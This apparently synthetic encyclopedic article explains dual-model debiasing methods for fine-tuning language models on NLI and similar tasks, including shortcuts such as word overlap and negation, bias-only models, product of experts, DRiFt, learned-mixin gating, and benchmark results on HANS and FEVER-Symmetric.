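# Training one model to correct another: reference models that flag hard or biased training instances in language-model fine-tuning

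## Shortcuts in training data and the idea of training two models

Dual-model training is a family of methods for adapting a language model to a task when the training data contain misleading regularities. A developer first trains a reference model, records which training instances it gets right or wrong and how confidently, and uses that record to guide the training of a second model, the main model. The developer deploys only the main model. Researchers proposed most of these methods between 2019 and 2023 and tested them mainly on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and on models of similar size, all very small by 2026 standards.

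A language model first learns to predict words in a very large body of text, which gives it a general command of the language. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller set of labelled instances of one task, until it gives a probability for each possible label.

The most common task in this literature is natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the usual training set, MultiNLI or MNLI, which has 433,000 such pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. In one pair, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain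 from dairy". The label is neutral, since a person can avoid meat and still eat dairy for reasons other than enjoying cheese.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over all n training instances as small as possible:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Every instance has the same weight.

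### Two shortcuts and where they came from

A rule that is right for most training instances lowers this average a good deal, regardless of why it is right. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020) call a rule a shortcut if it does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In work on text classifiers, "shortcut" usually means the feature behind the rule, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Wang, Wang and Yang (*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, 2021) note in their survey that dataset bias, spurious correlation and annotation artifact are other names for much the same thing.

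The two standard examples of shortcuts in NLI are word overlap and negation. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" and contains every word of it. If "judge" and "actor" are swapped in the premise, the overlap is still complete, but the premise no longer entails the hypothesis. A model that equates overlap with entailment therefore gets the first pair right and the second wrong. Contradictions in NLI data often contain words such as "not" and "never", so a model can learn to treat those words as evidence of contradiction. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, mention models that predict a contradiction between "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats".

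Both regularities come from how people wrote the data. For each premise, Williams and colleagues asked a paid online worker to write three sentences: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. SNLI, an older NLI dataset based on image captions, was built the same way. Workers under time pressure find quick ways to write such sentences, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified several in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Workers negated the premise to contradict it, added a purpose or a cause to write something merely possible, and made the premise vaguer or deleted words from it to write something entailed. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. The instructions may have contributed to these patterns, since their worked example turned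 dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both words ended up among the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI.

Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should do no better than guessing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. Its accuracy was 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI.

Replacing the workers with language models has not removed the problem. For *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), Proebsting had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b write hypotheses for part of SNLI, and BERT classifiers that saw only those hypotheses reached 86 to 96% accuracy. The classifier behind the 67% was weaker, so the two figures do not show how much worse the machine-written data are. A later version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited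 Text* (2025), adds that the models used much the same strategies as the human writers. It does not establish how much such artifacts harm a model trained on the data.

### Why ordinary training picks up the shortcut

In an example set of 1,000 training pairs, every word of each hypothesis also occurs in its premise, and 900 pairs are labeled "entailment" and 100 "not entailment". The shortcut of predicting "entailment" from this overlap gives the right label for the 900 pairs, which are called bias-aligned, and the wrong label for the other 100, which are called bias-conflicting. The proportions are close to those in the MNLI training set, where McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it (89% to 11%).

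Suppose the model starts out undecided and gives each pair a probability p = 0.5 of entailment. The gradient of the loss measures how strongly an instance pushes the model's score for "entailment" up or down. With cross-entropy, a pair labelled "entailment" pushes the score up with strength 1 − p, and a pair labelled "not entailment" pushes it down with strength p. At the first step every pair therefore pushes with strength 0.5:

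- towards "entailment": 900 × 0.5 = 450
- against it: 100 × 0.5 = 50

The net pull of 400 acts on the feature that the 1,000 pairs share, which is overlap. If overlap is the only feature the model can use, p rises until the two sides balance at 0.9, where 900 × 0.1 = 90 and 100 × 0.9 = 90. By then the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.33, and the model is right on 90% of the pairs without comparing the meaning of any two sentences.

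The majority is only part of the explanation. Suppose the model also had a feature with the value +1 when the premise entails the hypothesis and −1 otherwise. All 1,000 pairs would push the weight on that feature in the same direction, with a total of 500 against 400 for overlap. ERM would favour this feature, since relying on it could bring the loss close to zero. The model must therefore learn the shortcut because it is easier to learn: a network can detect repeated words long before it can work out who paid whom. Once the model relies on overlap, most of the remaining loss comes from 100 pairs, which a large network can memorise.

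A model can also handle some of the pairs that contradict the overlap rule by learning a second shortcut. Of the 261 such pairs in MNLI, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can classify these with a rule about negation and keep using the overlap rule elsewhere.

An experiment by McCoy and colleagues fits this account. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on pairs with subject and object exchanged, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", where its accuracy was 0%. Yet BERT does well on subject–verb agreement, which requires some ability to distinguish subjects from objects. The model probably contained the relevant information, but fine-tuning on MNLI did too little to train it to use that information.

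### Measuring the damage

An ordinary test set does not reveal any of this, because it comes from the same workers with the same habits. He and colleagues describe the problem as a difference between two distributions, P for the training data and Q for the data the model is later used on. The shortcut feature b may be equally common in both, but its relation to the label changes, so P(y | b) ≠ Q(y | b). In the running example, the probability of entailment given high overlap is 0.9 under P, and a test set can be built to make it 0.5 under Q.

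In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on fresh data from P, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share on data from Q. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) warn in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, that the gap between the two includes any difference in difficulty between the test sets, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of a shortcut. Their cleaner comparison keeps the test data fixed and changes the training data, but it needs plenty of labelled data from Q, which studies of NLI shortcuts seldom have. Comparing two models on the same OOD test set also avoids the mismatch in test difficulty, and is usually safer than relying on the gap.

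An evaluator can measure worst-group accuracy without a second dataset, by dividing the test data into groups and reporting the lowest accuracy among them. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) groups examples by their label and whether they contain the shortcut. For MNLI and negation, this gives six groups, because each of the three labels can occur with or without a negation word in the hypothesis. In the running example, a model that always answers "entailment" has an average accuracy of 90% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

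This measure is noisy because the worst group tends to be small. *UNMASK* (2026) still used the MNLI negation groups in August 2026. Its hardest group, neutral pairs with a negation, had 87 members, so a single answer moves the result by more than a percentage point.

Five test sets carry most of the evidence on dual-model training.

HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, consists of 30,000 NLI pairs made from sentence templates. It tests for reliance on word overlap and two narrower forms of it, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. The overlap rule predicts entailment for every pair, but only half are entailed, so a model that follows it scores 50% overall. Accuracy on the non-entailed half is therefore more informative.

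The MNLI hard split contains the test pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues got wrong. They caution that these pairs still contain shortcuts. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" a sign of the other two labels. The same objection applies to any method that simply deletes easy instances from the training data.

FEVER-Symmetric is a fact-checking dataset, in which a model must judge whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. In the original FEVER dataset, a model can often guess the answer from the claim's wording, since phrases like "did not" tend to appear in refuted claims. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) took 239 claim-evidence pairs, wrote a second pair for each that stated a contrary fact, and matched both claims with both pieces of evidence. Each claim in the resulting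 956 pairs appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so a model that sees only the claim can do no better than chance.

For Adversarial NLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write hypotheses that a trained model would misjudge, and had other people confirm the labels. They did this in three rounds against successively stronger models, which produced 3,200 test pairs. These pairs reflect whatever weaknesses the writers found in the BERT and RoBERTa models of 2019, rather than a single shortcut, so a low score on them has more than one possible cause.

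CivilComments is a dataset for classifying whether comments on news articles are toxic. The shortcut is to rely on mentions of demographic groups, which are correlated with toxicity in the training data. The version by Koh and colleagues has about 450,000 comments and records mentions of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White). Combining each identity with each of the two labels gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment may mention several identities, and which exclude comments that mention none. Splitting by label matters because a classifier could be equally accurate on comments about two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. With ERM, Koh and colleagues measured 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026)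 still uses the same 16 groups.

### Letting one model's mistakes guide another

He and colleagues point out that developers cannot fix the data just by deleting the words that serve as shortcuts. "Not" changes the meaning of a sentence, and a model that never saw it could not do the task. The problem is the association between the word and the label. A developer could instead mark every training instance that goes against the shortcut and give it more weight, but would have to know the shortcut in advance and pay for the annotation. In CivilComments, that would mean checking every comment for every identity.

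A reference model can supply the marks more cheaply. If it has learned only that overlap means entailment, it gives all 1,000 pairs in the running example a 0.9 probability of entailment, and the pairs it gets wrong are exactly the 100 bias-conflicting ones. Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023), in *FTFT*, describe the shared pattern and use the terms "reference model" and "main model" for its two parts. Written as a procedure, with training set D and validation set V, it runs:

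1. Train a reference model r on D, in a way that leaves it fallible.
2. For each instance i in D, compute a signal sᵢ from the behaviour of r on that instance.
3. Train the main model m on D, with sᵢ altering either the data or the loss.
4. Choose the settings of steps 1 to 3 by the performance of m on V. Discard r and use m alone.

Each step leaves a choice open, and the methods differ mainly in how they make the four choices.

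The reference model in step 1 has to make some mistakes, because a perfect one would fit all 1,000 pairs and single out none. One way to ensure this is to show the model only part of the input, such as the hypothesis without the premise. This produces a bias-only model, but the developer must already know where the shortcut lies. Other methods give the reference model the full input and weaken it by limiting its size, cutting its training short or choosing a loss that favours easy instances. These methods assume that a weak model will learn the shortcut before anything else. Dataset cartography relies instead on the time an ordinary model takes to learn, and sorts training instances by how the model's predictions on them change during training.

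The signal in step 2 can be whether r gets the instance wrong, which separates the 100 pairs from the 900 in the example. It can also be the probability that r gives to the correct label, here 0.1 for the 100 and 0.9 for the rest, which also distinguishes a near miss from a confident mistake. Or it can be how that probability changes over the epochs, the successive passes through the training data. None of these signals shows why an instance was difficult, and a pair with a wrong label can look just like a bias-conflicting one.

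In step 3 the simplest device is a weight wᵢ on each instance, so that the main model minimises

J(m) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(m(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If every wᵢ is 1, this is ERM again. Weights of 0 and 1 select a subset, and a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating an instance that many times. If the 100 conflicting pairs get weight 9, the opposing terms in the first gradient of the running example are 450 each, so they cancel and overlap has no net effect. A second method leaves the instance weights unchanged and combines the predictions of r and m inside the loss, so that repeating what r already predicts correctly does little to reduce m's loss.

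The results can depend heavily on step 4. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of tuning on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background, water or land, is the shortcut for the kind of bird. Their method reached 86.7% on the worst group when they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, but 62.5% when they chose by average accuracy. The lower figure is below the 72.6% of an ERM model tuned on worst-group accuracy. With the same change, Learning from Failure, an earlier dual-model method, fell from 78.0% to 44.1%. A method that needs no group labels in training may therefore still depend on them for tuning. Labelling 119 validation photographs was enough to keep the main result, but somebody had to know what the shortcut was to label them.

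## Known shortcuts: the bias-only model and the product of experts

A bias-only model is useful when a developer knows roughly where the shortcut is. The main model trains in combination with it, and so gains little from learning the easy answers that the bias-only model already provides.

### Building a bias-only model

He and colleagues built three bias-only models for NLI. One is a BERT classifier that receives only the hypothesis. Another is a bag-of-words model, which adds up the embeddings of the words in each sentence (the lists of numbers that represent them) and so has no information about word order. It cannot distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge". The last uses handcrafted features: the words the two sentences share, the words that occur only in the hypothesis, the degree of overlap, the difference in length, and whether "not" or "n't" is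 present. Their accuracy, in percent, was:

| Model | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.2 | 35.4 |
| Hypothesis only | 61.8 | 52.5 |
| Bag of words | 81.2 | 66.1 |
| Handcrafted features | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| BERT with the full input | 90.8 | 84.5 |

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, independently developed the same approach. Their bias-only model for word overlap is narrower. It is a linear classifier with five features, such as whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. Since HANS only distinguishes entailed from non-entailed pairs, they made the classifier split its remaining probability evenly between "neutral" and "contradiction". They also built bias-only models for questions about images, where the model receives only the type of question ("What color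 is"), and for questions about a text, where it picks the sentence whose words best match the question.

A high score shows that the chosen features predict the label in this dataset, but not that a model with the full input relies on them. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took instances that a partial-input model had classified correctly and edited the rest of the input so that a different label became correct. Full-input models could still use the edited context, even when the unedited part strongly suggested the original label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reports, however, that full-input models may still rely on the hypothesis alone, depending on the task and the data.

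A low score also doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, gave a model the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. One SNLI premise describes a boy smiling at the camera, and its hypothesis has him crying. The hypothesis-only model got the label wrong, but adding the noun was enough to get it right, because similar training pairs with "camera" in the premise and "crying" in the hypothesis are contradictions.

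A more useful check is whether the bias-only model fails once the shortcut stops working. The handcrafted model of He and colleagues had an F1 score of zero on the non-entailed half of HANS, so it identified none of those pairs as non-entailed. F1 combines the share of a class that a model finds with the share of its findings that are right. The hypothesis-only model, which had learned something about NLI data but not the overlap rule, scored between 16.7 and 44.4 on the three parts of HANS.

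### Fitting the residual

He and colleagues call their training method DRiFt, for "debias by residual fitting". A classifier produces a score for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Let f_s be the scores of the bias-only model, which receives the limited features I(x), and f_d the scores of the main model, which receives the whole input x. The procedure is:

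1. Train f_s on I(x) in the ordinary way, then freeze its parameters.
2. For each training instance, compute f_s(I(x)) + f_d(x) and turn the sums into probabilities.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss of those probabilities and update only f_d.
4. At test time, discard f_s and predict with f_d alone.

The main model thus learns the residual, the part of the answer that the bias-only scores leave unexplained. Adding scores before the softmax is the same as multiplying probabilities after it, because exp(a + b) = exp(a) × exp(b). If p_s and p_d are the two models' probabilities, the combined probability of label k is

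p_a(k) = p_s(k) p_d(k) / Σⱼ p_s(j) p_d(j)

This is a product of experts (PoE), and it is also what Clark and colleagues use under the name "bias product".

The gradient shows why the combination discourages the shortcut. Under ERM, an instance with correct label y pushes the main model's score for y up with strength 1 − p_d(y). Under PoE the strength is 1 − p_a(y), so it depends on both models. Consider the two extremes:

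- If the bias-only model is perfect, p_s(y) approaches 1. Then p_a(y) also approaches 1, the push approaches zero, and the main model learns nothing from the instance.
- If the bias-only model is uninformative, it gives each of the K labels a probability of 1/K. That factor cancels from the fraction, p_a equals p_d, and the instance has the same effect as under ERM.

When the bias-only model is confidently wrong and the main model is undecided, p_a(y) is close to zero and the push is close to its maximum of 1.

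In the running example, a bias-only model that knows only the overlap gives all 1,000 pairs a 0.9 probability of entailment. The main model starts undecided at 0.5, so p_a is also 0.9, and the pulls on the overlap feature are:

- towards "entailment": 900 × (1 − 0.9) = 90
- against it: 100 × 0.9 = 90

Under ERM, the pushes for and against using overlap were 450 and 50. With the product of experts they cancel, so training no longer pushes the main model to use overlap. Every pair still pushes the feature that tracks actual entailment in the same direction, for a total of 180. That is less than the 500 under ERM, which fits the slow convergence observed by He and colleagues, who trained BERT for eight epochs instead of four.

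The product can also undo a shortcut that the main model has already picked up. Suppose the main model gives 0.9 to entailment because of the overlap. The combined probability is then 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. The 900 entailed pairs now pull with a total strength of 11 and the other 100 with 99, so the net pull is 88 against the shortcut. The loss makes the same effect visible:

−log p_a(y) = −log p_d(y) + log Σₖ p_s(k) p_d(k) − log p_s(y)

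The first term is the ordinary loss. The last term is constant because the bias-only model is frozen. The middle term grows when both models put their probability on the same labels, so it penalizes agreement.

Instance weighting, which gives each instance a fixed weight, has no such term, but it is sometimes also called a product of experts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses "PoE" for a loss that gives each instance less weight the more confident the bias-only model is.

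### The cheating-feature test

He et al. first tested DRiFt on a shortcut they had added themselves. They put the name of a label and the word "and" in front of every SNLI hypothesis. In the training data, the name was the correct label with a set probability, the cheating rate, and was otherwise random. In the test data, it was always random. Their bias-only model was the hypothesis-only classifier, a realistic choice for a developer who suspects that something is wrong with the hypotheses but can't say what.

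With ERM, all three main models (BERT and two older networks, DA and ESIM) stayed accurate at low cheating rates. Their accuracy fell sharply above a rate of 0.6, and at 0.9 it was about 20% lower than without cheating. With DRiFt, the largest drop was about 5%. Neither method can work at a rate of 1, because the planted word then predicts every training label. The bias-only model is therefore perfect, and the main model receives no gradient.

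When the planted word rarely gave away the label, DRiFt was less accurate than ERM, because the hypothesis-only model also captures legitimate information, which the main model then fails to learn in full. When the planted word was known exactly, deleting the instances whose labels it gave away and training on the rest worked better than DRiFt.

Deletion did badly on the natural shortcuts, where nobody has such exact knowledge. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 54.9% after He and colleagues removed every training pair that the bag-of-words model got right. DRiFt with the same bias-only model kept accuracy at 82.1%. Its soft treatment leaves a usable gradient on instances that the bias-only model gets right with low confidence.

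On the non-entailed pairs in HANS, BERT trained with ERM had F1 scores of 7.8 on the lexical overlap part, 0.4 on subsequence and 11.9 on constituent. DRiFt with the handcrafted features raised these to 70.9, 41.2 and 61.0. Scores on the entailed pairs also rose, so the model had not merely switched to answering "not entailed". But MNLI accuracy fell to 81.7%.

The hypothesis-only version lost almost nothing on MNLI (84.3%) and scored 79.8, 23.7 and 40.8 on the three parts of HANS. He et al. suggest that its gains were smaller because it does not account for word overlap. That explanation fits two of the parts but not lexical overlap, where it scored higher than the other versions. They report no spread over repeated runs, and HANS results vary a good deal from run to run, so the lexical overlap score deserves little weight.

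The gains were smaller on "stress tests", which append phrases such as "and false is not true" to MNLI sentences. On the entailed pairs of the word-overlap test, handcrafted DRiFt lowered BERT's F1 from 19.2 to 15.0. He et al. point out that such phrases change both the input and its relation to the label, and DRiFt addresses only the relation.

The main model also needs abilities that the bias-only model lacks. DA compares the words of the two sentences ignoring their order, so it is nearly a bag-of-words model itself. Its accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.2% to 56.3% when it was trained against the bag-of-words model, because little remained for it to learn.

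### A gate for the bias-only model

The plain product trusts the bias-only model equally on every instance. Clark and colleagues let the main model adjust that trust. In their learned-mixin, the combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

where p is the main model's output, b is the bias-only model's, and g(x) is a gate. The gate is computed as softplus(w · h), with h the main model's last hidden layer and w a vector that training adjusts along with the other parameters. The softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), keeps the gate positive, so the model can't turn the bias-only prediction upside down. A gate of 1 gives the plain product, and a gate near 0 gives ERM.

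This leaves a loophole. The main model can close the gate, learn the shortcut itself and still achieve a low training loss. Clark and colleagues saw this happen, and added a penalty to the loss:

R = λ H(softmax(g(x) log b))

Here λ sets the strength and H is the entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally probable. With b = (0.9, 0.1), a closed gate makes the bias-only component (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69. The entropy falls to 0.33 at a gate of 1 and 0.07 at a gate of 2, so minimising the loss keeps the gate open.

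The penalty made a large difference on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test that adds a misleading sentence to each passage. ERM scored 42.5 F1 and the plain product 47.2. The learned-mixin scored 42.3, with an average gate of 0.13. With the penalty, its average gate rose to 5.16 and its score to 51.8, but the score on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 75.9.

On VQA-CP, a set of questions about images in which the typical answers differ between training and test data, most of the gain came from the gate itself. Accuracy was 39.2% with ERM, 39.9% with the product, 48.7% with the learned-mixin and 52.1% with the penalty. The order was different again on HANS, where BERT scored 62.4% with ERM, 67.9% with the product, 64.0% with the learned-mixin and 66.2% with the penalty.

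The figures with the penalty are optimistic because Clark and colleagues chose its strength on the test sets. They acknowledge this, and had no suitable validation data. The chosen strengths range from 0.005 to 2, so a developer without out-of-distribution data would have little basis for picking one.

### Training both models together

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) trains the bias-only and main models at the same time. The bias-only model is a branch added to the main network. One loss trains the branch to predict the label from the biased features, and the PoE loss trains the main model. The two models may share parts, such as a sentence encoder. The gradient of the branch's own loss must not reach these shared parts, because it would teach them the shortcut. After training, the developer removes the branch.

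Joint training avoids a separate training stage, but the bias-only probabilities keep changing while the main model learns from them. The reported gains are similar to those of two-stage training. With a claim-only branch, BERT's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.3% on FEVER-Symmetric and did not fall on ordinary FEVER data. With a hypothesis-only branch, it rose from 80.5% to 82.2% on the hard part of SNLI and from 77.6% to 79.2% on the hard part of MNLI. The same paper's debiased focal loss, which weights instances instead of multiplying predictions, did better on HANS and worse on FEVER-Symmetric.

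They also tested SNLI-trained models on twelve other datasets. PoE improved accuracy by 0.2 to 3.8 points on the ten datasets outside MNLI and slightly lowered it on the two MNLI sets, which share SNLI's shortcuts. They tuned the strength of the bias-only model on labelled validation data from each dataset, so the results don't show how well PoE works on data the developer has never seen.

A shortcut in the hypothesis and one in the word overlap between premise and hypothesis each need their own bias-only model. In these experiments, training with only the hypothesis-only model gave 60.4% accuracy on HANS, slightly below the 61.9% from ERM. Multiplying in the predictions of two bias-only models, one for each shortcut, gave 68.0% on HANS and 78.6% on the hard part of MNLI, close to or better than what each achieved separately.

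Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, had less success with three bias-only models. Their additional model used sentence length, which alone gives 41.3% accuracy on MNLI. The product of all three with the main model scored 61.5% on HANS, below their ERM baseline of 63.8%. Correcting for length alone lowered HANS accuracy to 59.5%, so adding the length model may have counteracted the correction for overlap.

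Their tests also show that a single correction can have a narrow benefit. Correcting for overlap with PoE raised accuracy by 7.2 points on HANS and by 2.2 points on a test of antonyms and similar word relations. But it lowered accuracy on several other adversarial sets, by as much as 3.8 points on pairs that contradict surface patterns in the hypothesis. The average over four general NLI datasets fell from 58.0 to 56.6.

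### How large is the gain on HANS?

Five experiments trained BERT-base on MNLI and used PoE to counter word overlap or a similar shortcut. The figures come from the three papers above, from *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) and from *Guide the Learner* (2023), for which Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar reran the code of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues with six random seeds. All figures are accuracies in percent, and guessing gives 50% on HANS.

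| Experiment | MNLI, ERM | MNLI, PoE | HANS, ERM | HANS, PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 84.2 | 83.0 | 62.4 | 67.9 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.5 | 84.2 | 61.9 | 66.3 |
| Liu, Zheng and colleagues | 83.5 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 71.0 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 84.2 | 82.8 | 61.2 | 68.1 |
| Modarressi and colleagues, rerun | 84.7 | 84.1 | 62.9 | 63.6 |

The original experiments show gains of four to seven points, but the rerun shows a gain of 0.8 points, with standard deviations of 2.7 for ERM and 1.9 for PoE, so there may be no real gain. Modarressi and colleagues found such discrepancies in several published methods and reported only their own reruns. The result on FEVER-Symmetric replicated better, with 64.3% for PoE and 56.5% for ERM.

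Xiong and colleagues tested DRiFt and PoE separately, although the algebra above shows that they are the same loss. With the overlap features, DRiFt scored 66.5% on HANS and PoE scored 68.1%, with standard deviations of 4.0 and 3.4 over five runs. DRiFt was also trained for twice as many epochs. A difference of one or two points on HANS is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

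### The argument behind the product

The case for PoE is a short piece of probability theory. Let b be the shortcut feature, g the genuine features and y the label. Bayes' rule gives

P(y | b, g) ∝ P(y | g) P(b | y, g)

If b and g are independent once the label is known, then P(b | y, g) = P(b | y). Applying Bayes' rule again to that factor gives

P(y | b, g) ∝ P(y | g) P(y | b) / P(y)

Training fits the product of the two models to the left-hand side of the equation. If the bias-only model supplies P(y | b), the main model has to learn the remaining factor, P(y | g) / P(y). When the labels are equally common, as they nearly are in MNLI, this factor is proportional to P(y | g), the prediction from the genuine features alone. When they are not, the main model's predictions leave out how common each label is, unless the developer corrects for P(y).

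The argument needs three premises:

- **Independence:** given the label, the shortcut carries no information about the genuine features.
- **Separation:** the bias-only model captures the shortcut and nothing else.
- **Calibration:** its probabilities match the actual frequencies of the labels.

None of them holds exactly in NLI data, and each failure has a different effect on the main model.

### When shortcut and genuine features depend on each other

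Clark and colleagues built synthetic versions of MNLI to test the independence premise. In the version where the premise holds, a token at the start of the hypothesis matches the label 80% of the time. On test data with random tokens, ERM reached 69.4% accuracy and a model trained without the shortcut reached 78.9%. PoE reached 76.3%, recovering 6.9 of the 9.5 points lost to the shortcut.

In the other version, a marker at the end of the hypothesis shows whether the token is reliable. For 80% of the pairs, the token matches the label with 90% probability, and for the rest it is random. The bias-only model receives the token but not the marker, so it is equally confident in both cases. PoE reached 71.9%, compared with 78.9% without the shortcut.

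The main model had learned to compensate for the bias-only model. Where the marker showed that the token was random, the training loss was lowest when the combined prediction ignored the token. Because the bias-only model was frozen, the main model could achieve this only by predicting the opposite. It still did so at test time, after the bias-only model was removed, giving the label the token indicated an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%.

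The learned-mixin solves this problem because it can set its gate to zero. The gate averaged 0.00 for unreliable tokens and 1.91 for the others, and the learned-mixin's accuracy was 75.8%.

Real data can contain signals like the marker in the synthetic data. About half of the MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule have a negation only in the premise, which signals that a bias-only model based on overlap is probably wrong. A main model trained with PoE could therefore learn to offset the overlap prediction whenever only the premise has a negation. Yet the gate did not help on HANS, where the learned-mixin scored below the plain product. A gate flexible enough to detect unreliable predictions can also suppress the bias-only model's predictions where the developer needs them.

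### When the bias-only model captures too much or too little

Both a hypothesis and a bag of words contain real information about the label as well as artifacts, as He et al. acknowledge. PoE reduces the gradient on every instance that the bias-only model predicts well, even when the prediction relies on real information, and He et al.'s models perform worse on MNLI as a result.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, measured how often that reduction is unnecessary. They took the instances that both a bias-only model and an ERM-trained BERT classified correctly. For each model, they removed one word at a time and recorded how far the score for the correct label fell. They then computed the cosine similarity between the two models' lists of score drops for each instance, which indicates whether the models relied on the same words. Two annotators judged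 1,000 instances, and their judgments agreed closely with the similarity measure.

On MNLI, a hypothesis-only model and the full model relied on clearly different words in 1,723 of 5,381 such instances, or 32%. In one of them, the hypothesis-only model used mainly the word "never" to predict a contradiction, while the full model also used the phrase "never worked" and the matching word "worked" in the premise. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that reducing the influence of these instances wastes training data. They add that a model that relies on different words may still be using a different shortcut. The 32% is therefore an upper estimate of the waste.

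The two researchers then worked with Modarressi on a loss that takes the difference into account. Modarressi and colleagues compute a saliency for each word, the size of the gradient of the model's output with respect to the word's embedding, multiplied by the embedding. The cosine similarity ρ of the two models' saliencies lies between 0 and 1, and the loss mixes PoE and ordinary cross-entropy (CE) accordingly:

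L = ρ* L_PoE + α (1 − ρ*) L_CE

The value ρ* is ρ raised to the power p_a(y)^β, where α and β are settings. When the combined prediction is right and both models rely on the same words, ρ* is close to 1 and the main model is trained with the PoE loss. If they rely on different words, it is trained mostly with the ordinary loss and can learn from the instance in full. When the combined prediction is wrong, the exponent is close to zero, so ρ* is close to 1 and the PoE loss applies whichever words the models rely on.

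On FEVER-Symmetric, with a claim-only model, this method reached 67.0%, compared with 65.2% for a fixed mixture of the two losses. The standard deviations are 2.0 and 2.3, so the benefit of the saliencies themselves is uncertain. The NLI experiments used a small general model instead of a bias-only one. HANS accuracy was 68.1%, about the same as the 68.0% of plain PoE with that kind of model, but MNLI accuracy was 82.8% instead of 81.1%. Comparing words seems to preserve some ID accuracy, as the argument about wasted data predicts, without making the model much more robust.

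A bias-only model that captures too little of a shortcut leaves the rest for the main model to learn. Developers can adjust the bias-only model's capacity so that it captures neither too little nor too much. For each shortcut, *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* (2022) trains bias-only models of several sizes, combines each with a main model in a product of experts, and keeps the bias-only model whose main model performs best on a matching challenge set. This selection requires labelled data on which the shortcut fails, and a developer who has such data could also train on it directly.

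### When the bias-only model is overconfident

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 90% of the pairs to which it gives a 0.9 probability of entailment are entailed. In the running example, the cancellation at 90 and 90 depends on the bias-only model being calibrated. If that model gives 0.99 instead, the entailed pairs pull with 900 × 0.01 = 9 and the others with 100 × 0.99 = 99. The main model then learns the reverse of the shortcut, and if overlap is its only feature, it eventually gives entailment a probability of about 0.08. If the bias-only model gives 0.7, the pulls are 270 and 70, and the main model keeps a weaker version of the shortcut, with a probability of about 0.79.

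Xiong and colleagues prove two general results of this kind for two-label tasks, assuming independence. The first is that once the calibration error exceeds a threshold, the main model predicts the label that the genuine features favour less and less often as the error grows. The threshold is lower when the genuine features leave more doubt about the label, which is common in language tasks, where people often disagree.

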